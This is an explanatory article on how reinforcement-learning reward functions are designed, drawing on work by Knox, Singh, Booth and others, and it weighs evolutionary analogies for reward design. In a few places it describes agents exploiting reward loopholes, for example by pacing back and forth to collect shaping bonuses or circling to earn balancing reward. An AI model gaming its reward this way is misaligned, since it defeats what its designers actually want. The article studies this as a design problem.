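# How reward functions are chosen in reinforcement learning, and whether evolutionary analogies fit

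## What a reward function is, and the two evolutionary comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving a number called the reward after each action, and adjusting itself to increase the total reward from later actions. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. It is usually computer code, though it can also be a second trained model. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and StarCraft, cool data centres and fine-tune large language models. In each case, a person or another program had to determine what would earn reward and how much.

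Introductory texts cover that decision only briefly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, observe that treatments of the subject often assume the reward function is given and fixed. In the field's standard textbook, they count four paragraphs on how to design one when no measure of performance is known beforehand. They add that the correct reward function for a task is rarely clear in practice.

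Animals also learn from rewards, such as the taste of food, and they did not choose what they find rewarding. This has led researchers to compare machine learning with evolution in two ways. In one comparison, natural selection corresponds to the algorithm that trains a program, and in the other, it corresponds to the people who design the training. Telling the two apart requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from a game.

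### Pac-Man as a learning problem

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, avoiding ghosts, and clears the level by eating every pellet. For a program learning to play, the environment is everything outside its direct control, including the maze, the ghosts and the code that computes the reward. An action is a move up, down, left or right. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action based on what is on the screen (strictly, it gives a probability for each action), and training means changing the policy. An episode is one game, which ends when the level is clear or a ghost catches the character.

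Suppose a designer simplifies the maze to 100 pellets and writes a reward function that gives 1 for each pellet and 0 for anything else. The arcade machine keeps its own score, which she can copy or ignore. Training is meant to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, rather than any single reward. The same policy will do better in some games than in others, so training increases the expected return, the average over many games.

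Designers often shrink later rewards before adding them up. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return counted from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. If γ is 1, a pellet counts the same whenever the character eats it. If γ is 0.9, a pellet eaten on the tenth move from now counts as 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If γ is 0, only the very next reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Many researchers also use it in tasks that do end, because, as Knox and colleagues note, it helps current algorithms to learn.

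The designer supplies the discount factor along with the rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express a goal, allows the designer either to supply rewards and discounts separately or to supply rewards that she has already discounted.

### The reward function and the task metric

Suppose the designer cares only about whether the program clears the level, so her task metric is the share of games in which it does. A reward of one point per pellet can rank policies differently from this metric, even though clearing the level requires eating every pellet. For example, one policy eats 90 pellets in every game and then always loses to the ghosts. Another clears the level in half its games, eating all 100 pellets, and loses after 40 pellets in the other half. Without discounting, the first policy has an expected return of 90 and the second has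 70, but the first clears the level in 0% of games and the second in 50%. An algorithm choosing between these two policies to maximize expected return would pick the one that never clears the level.

A bonus of 50 for clearing the level fixes this by raising the second policy to 95, while the first stays at 90. But the fix depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.99, a bonus that arrives on the 200th move adds only about 7 to the return counted from the start of the game, and with γ at 0.9 it adds practically nothing.

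The bonus also leaves another gap open. Knox and colleagues describe a video game in which the player can finish the level for certain with one action, or can first go after extra points and risk running out of time. A Pac-Man version, with invented values, runs as follows. One pellet is left, right beside the character, and eating it brings 51 points with the bonus. A piece of fruit worth 20 lies farther off, near the ghosts. If the character fetches the fruit and gets back, the total is 71; if a ghost catches it on the way back, the total is 20. With p as the chance of getting back, the detour has the higher expected return whenever

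71p + 20(1 − p) > 51

which holds for any p above about 0.61. A designer who counts cleared levels would not accept a 39% risk of losing for the sake of some fruit, or indeed any risk. Knox and colleagues call the value of p at which the two options come out equal the indifference point. They propose comparing it with the risk that people would tolerate, as a check on a reward function.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a stricter condition for a match between the designer's preferences and the reward, which goes to a separate learner. They match when, for any pair of policies, the designer prefers the one whose expected sum of rewards is higher at every horizon beyond some length. The pellet reward fails this test on the first pair above.

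Some reward functions pass by construction. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends rewards whose return a person can interpret directly. If the reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. If it is −1 for every step until the program reaches a goal, the expected return is minus the average time to the goal. The Pac-Man designer could do the same by giving a reward of 1 for clearing the level and nothing for pellets. But a beginner's policy, which moves more or less at random, may never clear a level, and then it gets no reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for helpful steps along the way, which is called reward shaping.

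"Fitness" means different things to different authors. In biology, it is reproductive success. In evolutionary algorithms, a family of search methods modelled loosely on natural selection, it is the score of a policy, and Knox and colleagues list it as closely related to return, which the learner maximises. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, uses the word for what the designer measures after training, which the learner never receives. In its example, a robot has to lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function adds up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The fitness is the rate of successful holds, so eight successes in ten attempts give a fitness of 0.8.

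### Inner loop and outer loop

The inner loop is a single training run, in which a learning algorithm changes the policy under a given reward function. The outer loop is any process, carried out by people or programs, that compares training runs and changes their design. The Pac-Man designer completes one pass through the outer loop by training a policy on pellets alone, seeing that it never finishes, adding the bonus and training again.

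*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states the outer loop's problem as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

R* = arg max E[F(A(R))]

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function, and A(R) is the policy that results from training with it. F is the policy's score on the designer's own measure, and E is the average of that score, since two runs with the same reward can turn out differently. The best reward function, R*, is the one with the highest average score. A candidate's rank depends only on the policy it produces, and R does not have to resemble F.

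A reward can be chosen in three ways. The first is for a designer to fix it once, which is natural when the rules of a game already define success, as with a point for a win at chess. People may still tune other settings between runs, such as how fast the policy changes, but no outer loop adjusts the reward.

People may instead revise the reward between runs. In what Knox and colleagues call trial-and-error reward design, the designer writes a reward function, trains a learner with it, adjusts the function based on what the learner does, and repeats until satisfied. Because the reward keeps changing, she needs some other way to judge when to stop, which may be an explicit task metric or only her impression of the behaviour. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters in small steps.

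A program can also search for the reward function. In the simplest case, it could try level-clearing bonuses of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 200, train a policy under each of the 21 reward functions, and keep the one whose policy clears the most levels. More elaborate systems have a language model write the reward code and rewrite it after each round. People still choose the range of candidates and the score used to rank them.

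Whether a reward changes during a run is separate from who chose it. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for self-driving cars whose penalty for collisions starts small and grows as the driving improves, until it reaches its proper weight. If an engineer writes that schedule in advance and never changes it, the reward varies within the run even though the engineer chose it only once.

The reverse case is more common and easier to overlook. Say the Pac-Man designer goes through twelve reward functions. Within each run, the reward function stays the same and the learning algorithm cannot change it. Over the whole project, however, she rejects eleven of them because of the behaviour they led to. A reward can thus be given and fixed within a run and still be an outer-loop choice, selected by its results across runs. Much of the dispute over evolutionary comparisons depends on whether a claim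 about the reward describes a single run or the whole project.

### Two places for natural selection

Steven Byrnes sets out both comparisons, with a Pac-Man program as his example, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where he rejects the first and prefers the second. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.)

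In the selection-as-training analogy, natural selection corresponds to the learning algorithm. The algorithm changes a policy in ways that tend to increase its return, and natural selection changed the brain, through the genome, in ways that tended to increase reproductive success. In the selection-as-designer analogy, natural selection corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code for training and running the Pac-Man program. The genome corresponds to that code, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run.

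| In biology | Selection as training | Selection as designer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The learning algorithm | The people or programs that design the training |
| Reproductive success | The return | The task metric |
| Genome | The policy's parameters, which training edits | The training code, including the reward function |
| Innate drives, such as hunger | Whatever preferences the trained model ends up with | The reward function |
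| Lifetime learning | What the finished model picks up while in use | The training run |
| Adult behaviour | The finished model's behaviour | The trained policy's behaviour |

The row for innate drives shows how much the two comparisons differ. If selection is the designer, hunger and pain are the reward function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this comparison. Agents maximise innate rewards over their lifetimes in an inner loop, while selection and mutation set the next generation's reward functions in an outer loop. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the same parallel, tracing the rewards of artificial systems to the engineer and those of animals to evolution. If selection is instead the training algorithm, hunger is a product of training, and the machine's reward corresponds to the number of an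 animal's offspring.

Byrnes's labels can be confusing here, because his "inner algorithm" (the policy) and "outer algorithm" (the learning algorithm that edits the policy) both belong to the inner loop as defined above.

### What would count for each comparison

Three kinds of fact bear on the choice between them: who sets the reward, how often it changes, and on what information.

The selection-as-designer analogy needs something outside the training run that picks reward functions by their results. Records of designers revising the reward after seeing how the trained agent behaves would support this analogy, which would be weaker if designers mostly wrote the reward once, straight from the rules of the task. The selection-as-training analogy depends less on who wrote the reward than on whether the policy is formed mainly by the learning algorithm, under a standard the algorithm cannot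 change. Its defenders have to account for the fact that a person writes a reward function on purpose, whereas nobody set reproductive success as a target.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as changing internal rewards slowly, over generations, with no clear fixed point at which the changes would stop. To compare this with machine learning, one would count the reward revisions per completed run and check whether the revisions ever end. If selection is instead compared to training, the relevant changes are policy updates, and a single run can contain a great many of them under one reward function.

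Information is harder to compare. The learning algorithm receives a stream of rewards during a run and can work out which moves tended to lead to reward. Natural selection acts only on differences in survival and reproduction, with no such record of an animal's separate actions. A human designer may have much more information than either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows for a designer who observes everything the learner observes and more, and the Pac-Man designer can replay a lost game, see which ghost cornered the character, and change the reward before any further training. A search program may have only the final percentage of levels cleared, or it may also have training statistics and written comments on the behaviour. How closely a designer resembles natural selection may therefore depend on how much information that designer has.

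## Why a good reward can differ from the goal

A designer who knows what she wants could reward it directly, but then a learner may never receive any reward, like the Pac-Man beginner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a general theory that covers such cases. They pointed out that reinforcement learning algorithms work the same way wherever the reward comes from. This makes the algorithms widely useful but leaves open what makes one reward function better than another. They proposed judging a reward function by how well a particular learner trained on it does on a separate measure of success.

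### The optimal reward function

The fullest statement of the idea comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). In slightly simplified notation, it reads

r* = arg max E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and r is one of the reward functions it could use. M is an environment drawn at random from P, a distribution of environments in which the learner should do well. The history h is everything that happens while A acts in M and learns from r. The fitness function F assigns h a single number, and E is the average over environments and chance. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness.

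The outer-loop formula given earlier scored the policy that training produces. Here F scores the agent's entire lifetime, including early mistakes, so a reward that leads to a perfect policy too late can score lower than one that quickly leads to a decent policy. The optimal reward also depends on the learning algorithm, so a different algorithm in the same environments may need a different reward.

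One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which equals the gain in fitness at each step. If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward gives one point per birth. Because it is among the candidates, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well on average. Only an experiment can show whether some other reward does better, and by how much.

### Hunger and thirst in a gridworld

Singh, Lewis and Barto ran their first experiment in the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a simulated six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them split the grid into four rooms. Food and water lie in two different corners, which are chosen at random and stay the same for the learner's lifetime of 75,000 steps. At each step the learner can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating ends hunger for a single step. It can drink only at the water. After a drink, thirst returns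 with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the learner is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing directly. But a learner that stays by the food soon becomes thirsty and can then no longer eat. To do well, it has to go back and forth between food and water.

The learner uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the discounted return that follows each action in each state. This estimate is called the Q-value. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one. Its state consists of its position and whether it is hungry or thirsty.

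The candidate reward functions ignored position. Each one assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the researchers tried 3,240 such functions. For every candidate they simulated lifetimes in randomly drawn environments under several settings of the learning algorithm, and credited the candidate with the average fitness under its best setting. Even one lifetime per candidate, at one setting, comes to 243 million steps. The best reward function they found was this:

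| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal ends hunger for only one step, so the learner is hungry nearly all the time and the top row usually applies. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the learner is thirsty, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. (In the bottom row, the reward is higher when the learner is thirsty, but Singh and colleagues set those cases aside because they are so rare.) Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a thirst penalty like the one in the top row.

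The thirst penalty helps because it makes a drink improve the reward almost at once. Under a fitness-based reward, a drink makes no difference to the reward until the learner has walked to the food and eaten. Q-learning passes such delayed benefits back one step at a time, so the learner needs many trips along the route to link the drink to the later reward. With the penalty, it can find out early that drinking is worthwhile and then work out the way to the food.

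The size of the penalty matters too. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some reward functions kept the learner free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this so much that the learner ate too rarely.

In a second result, the simplest fitness-based reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. A version that could also give a negative reward for each hungry step did better. The authors think this is probably because the Q-values start close to zero. A small negative reward on each hungry step makes actions the learner has already tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect. Part of what made the reward good in this experiment, then, was that it suited the algorithm's starting Q-values.

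Singh and colleagues present the experiment as a model of evolution. Food, water and the rules of thirst are the same in every environment, and the reward function captures them. The locations of food and water vary, so each learner has to discover them in its own lifetime. This fits the analogy between selection and a designer well. It is weaker evidence about how selection works, because the search simply enumerated reward functions, with no population, inheritance or mutation, though other researchers have since evolved rewards in simulation. The experiment supports the claim that if selection can tune innate rewards, it would tend to favour rewards for things that are only means to reproduction.

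### What the learner's limits have to do with it

The fitness-based reward would eventually lead the gridworld learner to the best policy if the learner lived long enough, the environment never changed, and the algorithm were certain to find that policy. The advantage of other rewards must therefore come from the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying one limit directly.

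The learner is a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, using a model of the grid that it builds from experience. The worm can be eight steps away, so a bird that looks only three steps ahead often finds no reward within its horizon. All its options then look equal, and it picks among them at random.

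The alternative reward still rewarded eating, but added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken from its current position, to encourage it to search the corridors systematically. The researchers looked for the best mix of the two at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so the choice of reward makes no difference. At depth 8 or more, the designer's own reward already led to optimal behaviour. In between, the mixed reward did better, and in some cases it improved behaviour at least as much as two extra steps of planning would.

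Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the gap disappears for unlimited learners, since such a learner would already do as well as possible with the designer's own reward. They did not prove this, and one experiment with planning depth cannot establish it for every kind of limit. For the conjecture to hold, "unlimited" must also mean more than unlimited planning. In a variant of the task, the bird plans as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when it is on the same square. Its model ignores where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting worms where it once found them. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps, a bird with the fitness-based reward ate about 1 worm on average, a bird moving at random ate about 61, and a bird with the best mixed reward ate about 409. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, a bird with the mixed reward ate about 65% as many worms per step as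 a learner that kept track of where it had looked, so the better reward made up for much of the defect in the model but not all of it.

One objection is that the researchers built these small environments to expose a particular weakness and chose the bonus to fix it. Partly for this reason, they added a standard test problem they had not designed, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The usual reward is −1 per step. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at every level of detail in the learner's representation except the coarsest.

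The same reasoning bears on why animals have drives for food and sex instead of a single desire for descendants. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that if someone fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world, wanting as many descendants as possible would be strictly better for evolutionary fitness than also valuing eating and sex. Someone without that understanding does better by valuing these intermediate steps too.

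### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A bonus for an intermediate step can also keep a learner from reaching the goal. Suppose reaching a goal five steps away earns 10, and the designer adds 1 for every step towards it, with no discounting. Going straight there earns 5 + 10 = 15. A learner that alternates between stepping forward and back for 200 steps takes 100 steps towards the goal, so it earns 100 without arriving. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem for a program that learns to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. If the designer adds a reward for balancing, the program may ride in circles, because it keeps earning that reward and turning towards the goal risks a fall.

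Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. They add to the original reward the quantity

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, s′ the state after it, and γ the discount factor. (F here is the added reward and has nothing to do with fitness.) The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

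[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one, so the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the learner starts, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

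In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. With no discounting, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so 200 steps of pacing back and forth earn nothing. Going straight to the goal still earns 15. With γ at 0.9, the first step forward earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4 and the step back loses 0.5. After discounting, endless pacing and the direct route each collect a total bonus of 5, but only the direct route also collects the reward at the goal.

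Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive factor, may then make a worse policy look best. A bonus outside this form can still be harmless in a given task, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The guarantee limits what the bonus can do. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a Q-learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus whose initial Q-values are shifted by the potential. The bonus thus amounts to an initial guess, which experience gradually overwrites. This is fine for speeding up a learner that will reach the best policy anyway. Singh and colleagues argue that for a learner that never reaches it, the reward may need to permanently change what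 the learner aims for.

Their example is a gridworld with two boxes, where the learner can eat only in the step just after it opens a closed box. In one condition, the boxes hold no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward function found here gives a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else while hungry, throughout the learner's life. The learner spends the first half of its life opening boxes, so it is ready when food appears, whereas the effect of a potential-based bonus could have worn off by then.

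The thirst penalty also lacks the form the theorem requires, because a learner can collect the relief from thirst repeatedly. If the penalty is too large, the learner keeps drinking at the expense of meals. A designer can therefore use a potential-based bonus, which won't change the best policy, or use one with a lasting influence and train the learner to find out whether the bonus is the right size.

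### Goals that a reward cannot express

All of this assumes that some reward could express the designer's goal, if only to an ideal learner. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that this is not always true of Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to convey a task to a learner, Bob. Alice can define the task by listing the acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking particular sequences of states and actions. Each of these methods can define tasks that no Markov reward function captures. To capture a list of acceptable policies, for example, the reward function must give them all the highest possible expected return and every other policy a lower one.

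In a summary for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to go all the way around a block in the middle of a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The state is the robot's position. If a Markov reward makes both circuits optimal, then a clockwise step and an anticlockwise step are both optimal on every square of the ring, because each belongs to an optimal route. A policy of stepping clockwise from one square and anticlockwise from the next is therefore optimal too, even though the robot moves back and forth between those two squares forever and never completes a circuit.

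This problem arises because the state doesn't record which way the robot was going. If it also included the last direction, the designer could give a reward of 1 for each step that continues in the same direction and 0 for a reversal, so shuttling would receive no reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that these counterexamples concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. They show that a reward may need more memory than the environment's state provides, but not that some goals have no reward that expresses them. One counterexample is also rather artificial because it requires the reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches.

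Even so, the problem extends beyond odd cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward. They checked this with an algorithm they had devised, which finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action, then solves for rewards that put the acceptable ones ahead. However, the algorithm works only when the environment is known, and even if Alice can express a task in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

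The algorithm also needs the list of acceptable policies. If the state is only the agent's position, a six-by-six grid with four moves has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10²¹, and a designer who could already pick out the good ones would have less need for a learner. Designing a useful potential likewise requires a fair idea of which states are promising. The optimal reward framework requires less knowledge of the solution but far more computation, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that the original exhaustive search does not scale. Given such inputs, theory can define a good reward function and sometimes find one. It does not explain how a person with a half-formed goal and time for a few training runs settles on a reward. Researchers have since studied this by watching people write rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty domain itself.

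## How practitioners write reward functions

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to reward what they want the learner to achieve rather than how they want it done. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives nearly the same advice, as Knox and colleagues point out. In Hungry-Thirsty, where a learner has to drink before it can eat, following this advice would mean giving a reward of 1 for each step when the learner isn't hungry and 0 for every other step. A designer who knows that drinking helps could build that knowledge into the learner's starting policy or initial estimates instead of the reward.

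Sutton and Barto don't always follow this advice. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto's textbook adds a bonus to one example agent's reward to make it explore. The textbook also describes trial and error as a way to find a reward. A few researchers have since studied how often designers use trial and error and how well it works.

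### What designers report

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) said they had refined their latest reward function by trial and error.

Respondents also described how they wrote the first version of their reward function, and could give more than one answer. Fifteen started from someone else's reward function, and 15 relied on intuition about how the agent would learn. Thirteen put in knowledge of how the agent should behave, which the textbooks advise against. Only 10 started from a performance objective for the task.

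Eighteen practitioners judged a reward function by watching the agent's behaviour after training, and 12 watched it during training. Fifteen plotted some measure of performance, but only 6 plotted the return, whose scale changes with every revision of the reward. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough, and 11 had responded to a plateau by changing the learning algorithm or its settings. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole that the agent was exploiting.

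These answers describe an outer loop in which people revise rewards in response to the resulting behaviour, as the selection-as-designer analogy requires. They don't show how long the loop runs, because respondents reported whether they had used trial and error, not how many versions they had tried. The survey also excluded anyone who had not designed a reward function that year, so it can't show how often researchers train on a reward that comes with the task.

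### An audit of driving rewards

Published reward functions provide further evidence that doesn't depend on designers' memories. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. For ten papers, they tried to reconstruct the complete reward function, usually by writing to the authors. They applied eight checks where they had enough information. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

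| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures among the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding behaviour that is only a means to a good outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | Giving a higher return to an outcome that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | Tolerating more risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
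| Learnable loophole | Encouraging bad behaviour that shows up in trained policies | No blatant cases, one milder case |
| Missing attribute | Leaving out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10, on a subjective reading |
| Redundant attribute | Measuring the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward to improve the learner's results | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
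| Incomplete description | Not stating the full reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine papers, and in seven of them the crash earned more. The other two passed this check but failed the next one, which measures how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would earn more than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety standards apply to all of the papers except one, which was about a racing game.

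The shaping rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that the researchers studied most closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes or discussed whether shaping could change the best policy. In the only one that discussed the harm shaping did, the racing car missed the best racing line because it was rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track.

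Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards were designed for only 8 of the 19 publications they surveyed. All eight teams had used trial and error, starting with a weighted sum of terms and adjusting the weights or the terms by hand until the learner's behaviour satisfied them. Later citations suggest a broader finding. Booth and colleagues, for example, write that all of the surveyed publications reported designing their rewards this way.

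The audit also contains some evidence in favour of trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes, and they suggest this is because designers who watch their trained agents would notice such behaviour and fix the reward. But watching an agent reveals little about outcomes it never produces. If the trained car neither stays parked nor crashes halfway, its designer may never find out that the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

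Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The designer may tune a shaping reward that she keeps separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the solution rather than the problem. She may also change the reward when the agent's behaviour teaches her something about what she wants, as long as the change reflects only that. They object that otherwise the designer is adjusting the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. A reward function tuned with one algorithm and short training runs may then work badly with another algorithm or a longer run.

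### Rewards that fit only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested this worry and gave it a formal definition. They call the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the context or contexts in which a designer tested her reward function r₁, and D a wider range of contexts. Then r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

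E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

In words, r₁ gives better results in the contexts where the designer tested it and worse results on average across the wider range of contexts. This follows the usual definition of overfitting in machine learning, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Here, the training data are the contexts where the designer tested the reward.

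The researchers used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. As in the original experiment, each reward function was a set of four numbers, here chosen from nine possible values. They removed some candidates that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of these for 2,000 episodes under each of several settings, and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. This score depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how good its final policy is.

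One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible 400,000, when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 further runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

To find out how common such cases were, the researchers ranked all 5,196 reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between discount factors and was 0.11 between two learning rates (how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected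 by chance.

The researchers compared four algorithms, Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Training took minutes per agent, so they tested only 107 reward functions, all written by participants in the study described below. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, 0.13 between PPO and Q-learning, and between −0.08 and −0.01 for the other four pairs. With so few reward functions, only the correlation between PPO and A2C was statistically significant.

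Chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement. An average of ten runs is uncertain, so even two batches of runs under identical settings would produce somewhat different rankings. There is a sign of this in the follow-up runs. At a discount factor of 0.8, the reward function that had won the original search averaged about 88,000 steps without hunger over 1,000 new runs, while the winner at 0.99, also tested at 0.8, averaged about 107,000.

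That second reward function gives 0.5 for every step without hunger and −0.05 for every other step, whether or not the agent is thirsty. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, and since every episode lasts 200 steps, it ranks policies exactly as the task metric does. It also performed competitively at a discount factor of 0.5. For PPO and A2C, the task metric itself was the best of the 107 reward functions. So although the rankings as a whole hardly agreed, the textbook advice produced a reward that worked well in several contexts. With a higher learning rate, however, the rescaled task metric did worse than the best alternative, averaging about 54,000 steps compared with about 77,000.

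Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If a researcher tunes a reward function using her own algorithm and then runs another algorithm on the same reward, the second may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learner.

### Thirty people and four numbers

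Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants from four US research universities: 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty, thinking aloud throughout. The software plotted the task metric and the return during training and showed where the agent spent its time. Participants received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

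On average, participants tried 4.1 different reward functions. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Participants could not express a potential-based bonus, the safe form of shaping, with the four numbers, because such a bonus depends on the states both before and after a step. Half of the participants explained at least once what they thought was wrong before they changed the reward. Others picked values more or less arbitrarily.

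The researchers then checked whether each submitted reward function was valid, meaning that the best policy under it does as well on the task metric as a policy optimized for that metric directly. They used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy when the environment is known, to rule out failures caused by a weak learning algorithm. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The reward function had to work for every placement, so the other 16 participants (53%) had failed to encode the task.

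At least 11 of those 16 had written a reward that worked in the easier layout. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, propose a method for this kind of problem. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program treats these as evidence about what she wants and infers one reward for all of them.

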